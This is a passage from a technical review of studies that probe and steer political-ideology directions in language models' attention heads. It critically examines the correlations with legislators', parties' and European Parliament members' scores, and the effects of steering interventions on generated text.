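where R is the percentage of sentences in 13 right-wing categories, such as free enterprise and law and order, and L is the percentage in 13 left-wing ones, such as welfare expansion and anti-imperialism. A programme with 30 percent right-wing and 18 percent left-wing sentences scores +12. Environmental protection counts on neither side, so a party can move towards zero just by writing more about the environment.

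The European scores come from the political scientists Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland, who applied the NOMINATE method to roll-call votes in the European Parliament. The first dimension of their scores is left–right position and the second is support for European integration, and Nourji predicts only the first.

The order of the two dimensions can change. In *Model-Based Learning of Latent Euclidean Embedding from Relational Data* (2026), a map fitted to more recent votes has European integration as its first dimension and left–right as its second. On that map, the conservative ECR group and the left-wing GUE/NGL group are close together on European integration but far apart on left–right. Anyone probing a recent Parliament should therefore check which dimension is left–right before fitting a probe.

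### The US probe on 411 parties

Kim and colleagues asked Llama-2-7b-chat for a statement by a lawmaker from each party, in a prompt that named the party and its country. As with the news outlets, they averaged the predictions of the 32 heads that performed best on US lawmakers. The correlation across 411 parties was 0.531, which is more than ten standard deviations above zero, so it isn't due to chance. In their conference slides, they call the performance "modest" and list it as a limitation.

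Party names could explain much of this result. Names that indicate a position, such as Communist Party or Conservative Party, are far more common among parties than among news outlets. By the same calculation as for the outlets, the probe could reach 0.531 if only 22 percent of the parties had such names, even if it guessed the order of all the others. The outlets would have needed 41 percent, which is implausible. A researcher could test this explanation by putting the same party names in the prompt with an invented country, or by using only parties whose names don't indicate a position.

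Pooling all the countries could also have lowered the correlation. If naming Sweden in the prompt moves every Swedish party's prediction to the left by the same amount, the parties stay in the same order relative to each other but are misplaced relative to parties in other countries. If such shifts made up half the variance of the predictions and were unrelated to the parties' real positions, a correlation of 0.75 within each country would fall to about 0.53 in the pooled data.

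The labels may have the same problem. König, Marbach and Osnabrügge (2013) estimated the positions of 388 European parties from 25 countries over more than 60 years. They found that estimates not corrected for country and period risk serious bias in about two thirds of their data. Computing the correlation within each country and averaging the results would be safer.

### How few parties the national figures rest on

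Kim and colleagues report correlations (ρ) of 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom. Other countries had weak or negative correlations. The paper does not state how many parties each country contributed. Party Facts, a website that links datasets on political parties, lists how many parties each country has in the Manifesto data, and the table uses these counts as upper limits. The 95 percent intervals are calculated from the transformed correlation ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which has a standard error of roughly √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)) for *n* parties.

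| Country | Correlation | Parties, at most | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.920 | 11 | 0.64 to 0.98 |
| Australia | 0.916 | 11 | 0.63 to 0.98 |
| Canada | 0.883 | 9 | 0.42 to 0.98 |
| United Kingdom | 0.845 | 17 | 0.56 to 0.95 |

The real numbers could be smaller. The test used little more than a third of the 1,133 parties in the 2019 version of the *Manifesto Project Main Dataset (Party Preferences)* (Volkens, Krause and colleagues, 2019).

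The possible values of Spearman's ρ depend on the number of parties, so a reported correlation limits how many parties it could be based on. With *n* parties and no ties, ρ must equal 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is an even whole number. For four parties, the three highest possible values are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. A correlation of 0.883 requires at least nine untied parties, and is possible with nine. New Zealand's and Australia's figures are impossible with eleven or fewer untied parties, but if two parties tie on one of the scales, the minimum for both figures is eleven. These three national figures are therefore probably based on about as many parties as the table gives. The British figure is possible with eleven untied parties, which would widen its interval to between 0.41 and 0.97.

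Because each country has few parties, it is also hard to tell whether the probe really works better in some countries than in others. If its true correlation were 0.53 everywhere and 50 countries had eight parties each, the highest national correlation would typically be about 0.93 and the lowest about −0.45. Chance alone could produce both the high correlations and the negative ones.

Chance is a less likely explanation for why all four strong examples are English-speaking countries. Their combined correlation is about 0.89 (interval 0.77 to 0.95), although Kim and colleagues may have chosen these examples because their correlations were high. Llama-2's training data probably includes more text about these countries, but their party systems also resemble the American one more than most do. Testing Ireland would help separate these two explanations, because there is plenty of English text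 about its politics but its two traditional main parties grew out of a civil war rather than a left–right divide.

### New probes for the European Parliament

Nourji's dataset covers 695 members, from 15 countries, of the European Parliament that sat from July 1999 to May 2004. The prompt is the same as for the US, except that the description is "a politician in the European Parliament" and the year is 1999. Nourji fitted a new probe to every head in the same way as for Congress. The US column below averages each model's best-head correlations for the three Congresses from 1999 to 2005.

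| Model | US, 1999–2005 | European Parliament, 1999–2004 | Training minus held-out, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.832 | 0.415 | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.870 | 0.667 | 0.075 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.807 | 0.458 | 0.169 |

With this many members, the best of 1,024 useless heads would reach only about 0.12, so all three models carry some information about European positions. Since 57.1 percent of the members have scores to the right of zero, a probe that put everyone on the correct side but ordered each side at random would score about 0.735. All three models score lower than that, so they must put many members on the wrong side, rather than only missing fine distinctions.

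One can read these numbers as a measure of what share of members the model has stored anything useful about. Llama-2 would score 0.415 if it placed 21 percent of the members perfectly and gave everyone else the same middling score. If it scattered the others at random instead, it would have to place 42 percent perfectly to get the same score. For Llama-3.1, the corresponding shares are 50 and 67 percent.

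The last column of the table shows how much worse the best head did on held-out members than on the members used to fit its probe. This gap was at most 0.023 for the 116th Congress. It was larger for the European probes even though they were fit on more people, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference. When the signal is weak, more of what a probe's 128 weights can fit is noise.

### Why the European results are weaker

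The age of the data is not the main cause, since probes for Congresses of the same years did almost as well as those for 2019. The comparison slightly favors the US, because many members from 1999 to 2005 stayed in Congress long afterwards and kept appearing in the news. Limiting the comparison to politicians who had left office by 2005 would remove this advantage.

A shortage of text is the most plausible explanation. Even a little-known US representative gets regular coverage in English, while a Portuguese or Finnish member of the European Parliament may get hardly any. Nourji suggests analysing each member state separately. If British and Irish members were much easier to place than others, that would support this explanation, although it would not show whether the amount of text or its language made the difference.

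Language could matter even when there is plenty of text, because a model may not connect what it has read in Italian to a name in an English prompt. Nourji notes that broader multilingual training might help explain why Llama-3.1 did best, but Qwen-2.5 also had broad multilingual training and did little better than Llama-2. In *Polar*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured political bias in the outputs of 38 models, using the probabilities they assigned to multiple-choice answers, and found that the results varied with the language and with whether the questions concerned the US or South Korea. Running the European prompts in each member's own language would directly test whether language matters here.

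Left and right may also mean something different in Europe. *The Left-Right Ideology*, a project at the MZES research centre in Mannheim, assumes that party competition changes the meaning of the two terms across countries and over time, while Rile stays fixed. Trastulli, in *Two is better than one?*, points out that most indexes built on the Manifesto data assume a single left–right dimension. *Multi-polarization during the 9th European Parliament* (2025) reports that alliances shift with the subject of the vote and that attitudes to European integration form a second dimension of conflict.

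This explanation fits the party test much better than Nourji's experiment. A probe trained on American politicians will misplace a party that combines generous welfare with strict immigration rules if American politicians rarely hold both views. But Nourji fitted the probes to European scores, so they could have found a direction that encoded those scores even if it differed from the American one. A different meaning of left and right can make a refitted probe less accurate only if the model does not represent European politics along that scale.

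For the party test, separate economic and cultural probes might transfer better than a single probe. Hu and colleagues found that their directions for separate political concepts detected slant in new kinds of text better than a direction trained on a single left–right axis. For less polarised countries, Kim and colleagues suggest describing each position as a mixture of three or more extreme types instead of a point on a line. A party might be 50 percent socialist, 30 percent nationalist and 20 percent liberal.

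Some of the European probes' accuracy might come from recognising members' nationalities from their names. If differences between national delegations accounted for 17 percent of the variation in members' ranks, a probe that detected only nationality could reach Llama-2's correlation of 0.415. The true share is probably lower, because *Multi-polarization during the 9th European Parliament* finds that members rarely vote in national blocs, though it studies a later Parliament. Computing the correlations within each country would show whether the probes rely on nationality.

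The probes' accuracy might also differ between political groups. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), a language model predicted the votes of centre-left and progressive groups best and those of groups at the edges of the political spectrum worst. The same weakness in the probes would matter because misplacing someone at the end of a ranking usually lowers Spearman correlation more than misplacing someone in the middle.

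### Do the same heads carry both scales?

Nourji's comparison of head accuracies between prompts also covers the European Parliament. The correlation can be high even if every head is less accurate there, as long as the same heads are relatively accurate on both legislatures.

| Comparison | Correlation of head accuracies |
|---|---|
| 116th Congress and three earlier Congresses | 0.95–0.99 |
| 116th Congress and European Parliament | 0.85–0.92 |
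| Either legislature and the name-only control | 0.48–0.62 |
| Comparisons with shuffled scores | below 0.25 |

The name-only control is the letter-reversal task. Nourji concludes that the model has a partially shared structure for political ideology across legislatures.

Layer depth alone could produce much of this agreement. Suppose the heads fall into three equal bands, such as early, late and middle layers, and every head in a better band is more accurate than every head in a worse one. Even if the order within each band were random and unrelated between the two legislatures, the head accuracies would still correlate at 1 − 1/3² ≈ 0.89, which is in the middle of the range for the US and Europe.

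Real layers are less neatly separated, but accuracy does depend strongly on depth in all these models, as it does for Tam's party classifier.

The shuffled scores can't rule this out, because shuffling removes the signal from every layer. The middle layers then no longer do better than the early ones, so the two sets of accuracies have no depth pattern to share.

The name-only control is more relevant because it keeps real scores and the same network. If depth had the same effect in every task, the control would agree with the political prompts about as well as they agree with one another. But the prompts also differ in format. The US and European prompts are nearly identical and both end in "said that", while the control's reversal prompt ends just before the model has to output a letter. This difference alone may cause information about the politician to reach the last token at different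 layers.

Two further analyses would be cheap, because they reuse the recorded activations:

- Subtract each layer's average accuracy from its heads and correlate what remains. If the correlation between the US and Europe stayed high, particular heads would matter and not just their depth. With 32 heads in each of 32 layers, chance correlations would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03.
- Fit probes for the politicians' birth years to the same activations. If the best heads for birth year were also the best for ideology, the overlap would show where the model carries facts about people in general, not politics in particular.

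### Shared heads and shared directions

Even if the same heads encoded both scales, they could encode them along different directions. For example, the first number in a head's activation might track the positions of American legislators and the second those of European ones. Separate probes would do well on each group, and the head would rank near the top for both. But the American probe would put all its weight on the first number, so it would do no better than chance on Europeans.

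Nourji never applies the US probe to European members, so the experiment doesn't distinguish this case from a single shared direction. The party test is relevant because its weights came entirely from Congress. If a correlation of 0.531 held up under the check for telling names, it would be evidence that part of the direction is shared, but it would not show that the direction also places individual Europeans.

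The missing test is to apply the weights fitted to Congress to the European activations and compare the result with that of a newly fitted probe. Because the new probes overfit, the US weights could do better, which would be strong evidence for a shared direction. If they did much worse, researchers should also test the European weights on the Congress activations. Measuring the angle between the two sets of weights is less reliable, because noise in the European weights would make the directions look different even if the model used the same one for both.

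## What the direction does when the model writes

The tests on legislators, outlets and parties apply the probe at the end of a prompt. Researchers can also apply the probe's weights at every token while the model writes, or add them to the activations to see whether the text changes.

### Reading an essay token by token

Kim and colleagues asked their models for essays on issues such as immigration without requesting any political viewpoint. At each new token *t*, they took a head's 128 numbers and applied the weights they had already fitted to legislators:

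ŷ(t) = θ·x(t).

The examples come from head 1 in layer 16 of Mistral, the model's second most accurate head. In the immigration essay, the readings are liberal where the text lists the benefits of immigration and conservative where it discusses the problems immigration might cause.

The researchers checked these readings only by eye, and partisan vocabulary alone might produce the pattern. A harder test would use sentences that mention an argument and reject it, such as "It is a mistake to say that immigrants take jobs away from citizens." If the reading stayed conservative to the end of that sentence, the probe would be responding to the phrase rather than the position.

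The essay sets out both sides and endorses neither, yet the readings swing from one side to the other, so a reading is not the model's own opinion. The readings seem to follow whichever view the essay is describing. This is expected, because the researchers fitted the probe on prompts that asked the model to speak for Elizabeth Warren, Rand Paul and 550 others. To do that well, a model has to know other people's views but doesn't need any of its own.

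### Why zero is not a neutral point

Kim and colleagues also collected readings from 90 essays per model, using the 96 most accurate attention heads. The prompts were neutral, such as a request to summarise the debate on gun control.

| Model | Average reading | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.054 | 0.349 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.048 | 0.356 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.143 | 0.649 |

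All three averages are slightly right of zero, and the researchers describe Mistral as leaning slightly further right than the others. But when the same models wrote statements beginning "I believe that", without steering, GPT-4o rated the average statement left of centre for all three. The prompts differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it is a good reason not to take a positive reading as a sign that a model is conservative.

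A DW-NOMINATE score of zero is not a neutral political position. With parties of equal size averaging −0.38 and 0.51, the average lawmaker scores about 0.07, so the readings for Llama-2 and Vicuna are slightly to the left of the average member of Congress. The change of setting can also shift the readings, because essay tokens differ from the end of a prompt about a politician in many non-political ways. Any constant difference in the activations moves every reading by the same amount, which could also happen with news outlets.

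Kim and colleagues interpret Mistral's larger standard deviation, 0.649, as greater diversity of perspectives. That seems doubtful, because the spread of the lawmakers' own scores is only about 0.46. If Mistral's readings follow a bell curve, around 13 percent of them fall outside the scale from −1 to +1. Ordinary words in a balanced essay don't express views more extreme than those of anyone in Congress, so much of the spread probably comes from non-political variation.

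The difference between two readings is safer to interpret than a single reading's distance from zero. A researcher could compare the readings for two essays that the same model wrote from the same prompt, or subtract from each reading the average for texts that human raters consider centrist.

### Partisan scores before and after chat training

*The Neutral Mask* has the same problem with zero, though it uses a different probe. Tam compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after training as a chat assistant, giving both versions 84 prompts, including political ones ("Abortion access in America should be...") and one about cooking steak. The score is the position of the layer 18 activation along the direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets in the chat version's activations.

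| Input | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic tweets, chat version | −0.086 | 0.073 |
| Republican tweets, chat version | 0.080 | 0.097 |
| 84 prompts, base version | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| 84 prompts, chat version | 0.169 | 0.070 |

Taken literally, these scores would put the chat version to the right of the average Republican member's tweets. Its answers were balanced summaries.

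Tam used a sparse autoencoder to split the average of 0.169 into parts. A constant accounts for 0.114, the autoencoder's features for 0.041, and error for the rest. Most of the 0.041 comes from one feature that responds to numbered points, citations and a formal tone. Republican tweets dominate the examples that activate it most strongly, so a formal answer scores as slightly Republican whatever its content.

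Tam attributes the constant to where congressional tweets fall on the scale. The constant can't be the tweets' average score, because both parties' averages are below 0.114, so the overall average must be too. It may depend on how the autoencoder happens to divide an activation between a baseline and features.

The chat version's scores cover less than a quarter of the range of the base version's. Tam concludes that chat training leaves the partisan structure intact but cuts its connection to the output. The scores alone can't establish what happened to the model's stance. Tam warns that because the direction was fitted to the chat version, the base version's scores on it have no clear partisan meaning. Also, the base version continues the prompt's sentence, while the chat version starts a reply.

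The base version also doesn't express a single stance in its text. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the voice of that conservative think tank, and "The ACLU fights for..." in the voice of the civil liberties group, using "we". These prompts had the highest and lowest scores, 1.253 and −0.500. If the scores have any political meaning, they seem to reflect the speaker the model is imitating.

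Tam's better evidence comes from the experiment described earlier, which added the same features to both versions' activations. At the highest strength, a feature linked to attacks on Joe Biden raised the score by 1.46, almost nine times the gap between the parties' average tweets. The base version then called federal diversity programmes a joke, while the chat version still described them neutrally. But the probe direction can still affect what the chat version writes, because Tam's earlier experiments made it produce partisan text by shifting its activations along the whole direction.

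### When the model adopts a viewpoint

Researchers who use one probe across many texts assume that its direction keeps the same meaning whatever role the model is playing. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested this kind of assumption in *Persona Perspectives*, using eight chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. Under each instruction, they built 33 directions from pairs of opposite words, including liberal–conservative and good–bad.

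Researchers placed 9,493 common words on two directions in Llama 3.1 8B, one between "liberal" and "conservative" and the other between "good" and "bad". With no instruction, the words' positions on the two directions had almost no correlation (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (correlation 0.75). Under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (correlation 0.79).

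They also trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements with no persona, then applied them unchanged to disputed claims. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86 percent with no persona, 98 percent under the liberal persona, and below 50 percent under the conservative persona. The linear probe still accurately separated true from false uncontroversial statements under both personas, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed this shift.

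This is good evidence that the relations between directions depend on the role, but less direct evidence about the legislators' direction. Kozlowski and colleagues didn't test a DW-NOMINATE probe, and a change in the angle between two directions doesn't show which of them moved. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaging activations over the prompt instead of using its last token made the differences about half as large.

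A researcher could run the 552 politicians' names under each persona and apply one fixed legislator probe. If every prediction moved by the same amount, only the zero point would have shifted. If the politicians' predicted order changed, readings from different personas would not be comparable.

### Adding the direction to the activations

To test whether the direction affects the text, Kim and colleagues replaced the activation *x* of each chosen head with

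x′ = x + α·σ·θ,

where θ is the head's fitted weights, σ is an estimate of the standard deviation of its activations, and α sets the strength. Negative values of α push towards the liberal end. They applied the change in the *K* most accurate heads at every token the model generated. This necessarily moves each head's own reading, by ασ(θ·θ), so only the text can show whether the rest of the model responds.

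The researchers asked three models for statements on nine issues, each beginning "Regarding [the issue], I believe that". They used six values of *K* from 16 to 96 and seven strengths from −30 to 30, which gave 1,134 texts. GPT-4o rated each text on a seven-point scale. Ten people, balanced between the parties, also rated 21 of Llama-2's texts, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (intraclass correlation of 0.91).

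The scale in the rating prompt runs from conservative (1) to liberal (7), but the published plots run the other way, so the researchers presumably reversed the ratings. The sample texts support this, because those with positive α are clearly more conservative.

The correlation between steering strength and rated conservatism was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. These figures cover only the three largest values of *K*, and steering was weaker with fewer heads. Kim and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 is more sensitive to the intervention. Alternatively, the same α may produce a larger change in Llama-2, since the change also depends on the size of the weights and activations.

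The effect was positive for every issue but most reliable for immigration and abortion. At α = 20, Llama-2's statement on immigration called for admission on merit and rejected "socialism or globalism". Its statement on same-sex marriage kept the liberal position that everyone has the right to marry a partner of their choice, but added the conservative one that marriage is between a man and a woman.

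Steering also worked on two events after Llama-2's training cutoff, which the prompt described in neutral bullet points. The correlations were 0.479 for a law on nuclear energy and 0.470 for the 2023 car workers' strike. Each comes from only 21 texts, and the usual threshold for statistical significance at that sample size is about 0.43. Steering in either direction produced support for the nuclear law, but the liberal version stressed the climate and disadvantaged communities, while the conservative one stressed independence from Russia and China.

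Stronger pushes damage the writing. Beyond ±30, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40 percent of each model's texts coherent, and at −50 an essay on abortion repeated one phrase endlessly. Kim and colleagues report no control that uses a random direction to disrupt the text equally. Random damage is unlikely to produce opposite political positions in the right order, but it could explain some of the change in ratings at high strengths.

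### Early and late layers

The effect of an intervention depends heavily on which layers the attention heads are in. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.540 between the strength of the intervention and the slant of the model's text when they intervened on heads below layer 22, and −0.022 when they intervened on heads from layer 22 on. Yet some heads in the late layers predict legislators' scores about as well as the best heads in the middle layers.

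This is probably because late heads carry a copy of information that earlier layers have already used to shape the text. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), which steers DeepSeek and Mistral models, similarly reports that very late layers mainly influence fluency.

The early and late interventions may also have differed in strength. Only one of Llama-2's ten best heads is in layer 22 or later, so if the researchers took the 96 best heads and divided them at that layer, the late intervention changed far fewer heads. Intervening on equal numbers of heads, with pushes of equal size, would give a fairer comparison. The sample may also be small. The paper's text describes this as a test on Llama-2, although a figure caption lists all three models. With one model and one value of *K*, there would be 63 texts, too few to rule out a correlation of about 0.2.

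### The best direction for reading and for steering

A probe's weights may be a poor direction to push along, so a weak steering effect doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions ranging from a probe that corrects for irrelevant variation to the difference of means. They adjusted every push to have the same effect on the model's predictions for neutral text. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was.

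The earlier two-number example for Tam's tweets shows why. There, x₁ = party + n and x₂ = n + e, and the probe subtracts x₂ from x₁ to cancel the irrelevant *n*. Pushing the activations along the probe's weights therefore raises x₁ and lowers x₂. But Republican and Democratic tweets differ on average only in x₁, so lowering x₂ is a side effect that may disturb something unrelated to party.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) steers Llama 3.1 8B with a difference of means instead of probe weights. An even simpler option for the legislator probe is to raise the ridge penalty λ. As λ grows, the weights approach a multiple of Xᵀy, which is close to a difference of means when the scores fall into two party clusters. Llama-2's best head still reached 0.843 at λ = 1,000, so researchers could steer with these weights, rescaled to the same length, with almost no loss of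 accuracy. If Sadeghi and Becker's result carries over to ideology, the published correlations understate how well steering can work.

### Judging, voting and rewriting

If the direction represents ideology in general, shifting a model's activations along it should affect more than the opinions the model writes. Zhang tested this in Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, using probes fitted to the 116th Congress in the same way.

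In the first task, Llama-2 judged whether 240 political statements, which GPT-4o-mini had written in the names of 40 lawmakers, leaned liberal or conservative. It labelled most of them conservative when Zhang pushed 32 of its attention heads to the left, and the overwhelming majority liberal when Zhang pushed those heads to the right. Zhang compares this to a change of viewpoint, since a moderate statement looks conservative from the far left.

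The table gives the correlation between strength and the average label. A negative value means that a push to the left produces more conservative labels.

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

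These signs follow Zhang's description of the results. The number coding stated in the paper, with liberal as +2, would reverse them.

The correlations look stronger than they are. Each uses only seven points, the average label at each strength, and averaging removes the variation between statements. With seven points, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.75 to be statistically significant, and five of the fifteen fall short of that. The correlations also don't measure the size of the effect, because a tiny but steady change can produce a correlation of −0.99.

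The opposite signs are harder to explain. Llama-3.1 usually gives more liberal labels when Zhang pushes it to the left. Zhang suggests that this model merges its own position with its judgement of bias. A simpler explanation is that the push makes "liberal" a more likely next word. But the sign also changes at 32 heads for Llama-3.1 and at 16 for Qwen, so neither explanation covers every result. The direction clearly affects these judgements, but the probe's accuracy alone doesn't predict which way.

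Steering barely changed the models' simulated votes. Zhang asked the models whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump "as a liberal" and "as a conservative". The liberal persona chose Biden at nearly every steering strength. With the conservative persona, steering to the right made Llama-3.1 more likely to choose Trump, as expected, but made Llama-2 more likely to choose Biden and hardly affected Qwen.

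Zhang infers that voting may depend on partly separate representations. The test can't support that conclusion, because the prompt states the voter's ideology, which nearly determines the answer. Zhang's later thesis also raises this possibility. An effect of the direction would be easier to detect if the prompt asked how a moderate would vote and the test measured the probability of each name instead of recording only the chosen one.

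In the third task, Llama-2 had to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. Pushing the model left or right shifted GPT-5's ratings of the rewrites in the corresponding direction. One leftward rewrite added "systemic oppression" to a statement about transgender rights, while the rightward rewrite of the same statement was incoherent.

### From text to images

Zhang's thesis applies a probe fitted to politicians' names to the image tokens of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes pictures and text together. Besides the official portraits, the thesis tests the probe on 1,367 pictures that members of Congress posted on Twitter. Members' average probe scores correlated at 0.58 with their DW-NOMINATE scores.

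Like the portrait result, this result could come just from separating the parties. The model may also recognise the politicians, and the posted pictures include graphics and memes that could contain partisan text. Pictures without text or recognisable people would be a better test.

The steering results are only anecdotal. Zhang pushed an image generator, Janus-Pro, along the direction. For the prompt "A politician", Zhang describes softer facial expressions when the model was pushed left and stiffer postures when it was pushed right. For Hillary Clinton, pushes of ±100 produced a Zhongshan suit in the left direction and a black leather jacket in the right. The thesis reports no ratings of the images and no comparison with random pushes.

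### Whether the model normally uses the direction

Interventions provide evidence that changing the activations along this direction changes the output, which probe accuracy cannot provide. *Representation Without Control* (2026) rightly argues that reading and steering together are a stronger test than either alone. Even together, they don't prove that the model relies on the direction when it writes without intervention, because the intervention could work through a route that the model rarely uses for ordinary text.

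Removing a direction is a more relevant test of normal use than pushing the model along it. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam tried both on 150 political prompts in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. With a rightward push, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with "a nightmare for taxpayers", in a quotation it attributed to the Republican Mo Brooks. Tam could not trace the quotation. A leftward push produced praise for a fairer system. But two of the five published examples don't fit this pattern. With a rightward push, the model cited medical groups opposed to repealing Obamacare and defended the legality of expanding the Supreme Court to 13 seats. Tam reports no success rate for the full set.

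Tam removed the direction by setting the activation's component along it to zero at layer 18. The model then wrote a plain biography of Bernie Sanders, but its text on Medicare for All still sounded conservative and its text on Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that partisanship may have several dimensions, or that later layers may restore it. The published examples don't include the unmodified text, so readers can't tell what the removal changed.

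*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that features a probe relies on can have little effect on the model's answers. It removes sparse features from a model that classifies statements as true or false. Removing features important to both the probe and the model flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features important only to the probe and 1 percent for random features. Yet the probe's output changed most when the features important only to the probe were removed.

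For legislators, a better test would swap values that occur naturally. A researcher could run the prompts for Elizabeth Warren and Rand Paul, then replace only the component of Warren's activations along the direction with Paul's, so that the change is exactly as large as the real difference between the two values. If the statement the model writes for Warren became more conservative, that would be good evidence that the model uses the direction when it writes statements for politicians. If replacing the heads' entire activations had a much larger effect, most of the information the model uses would lie outside the direction.
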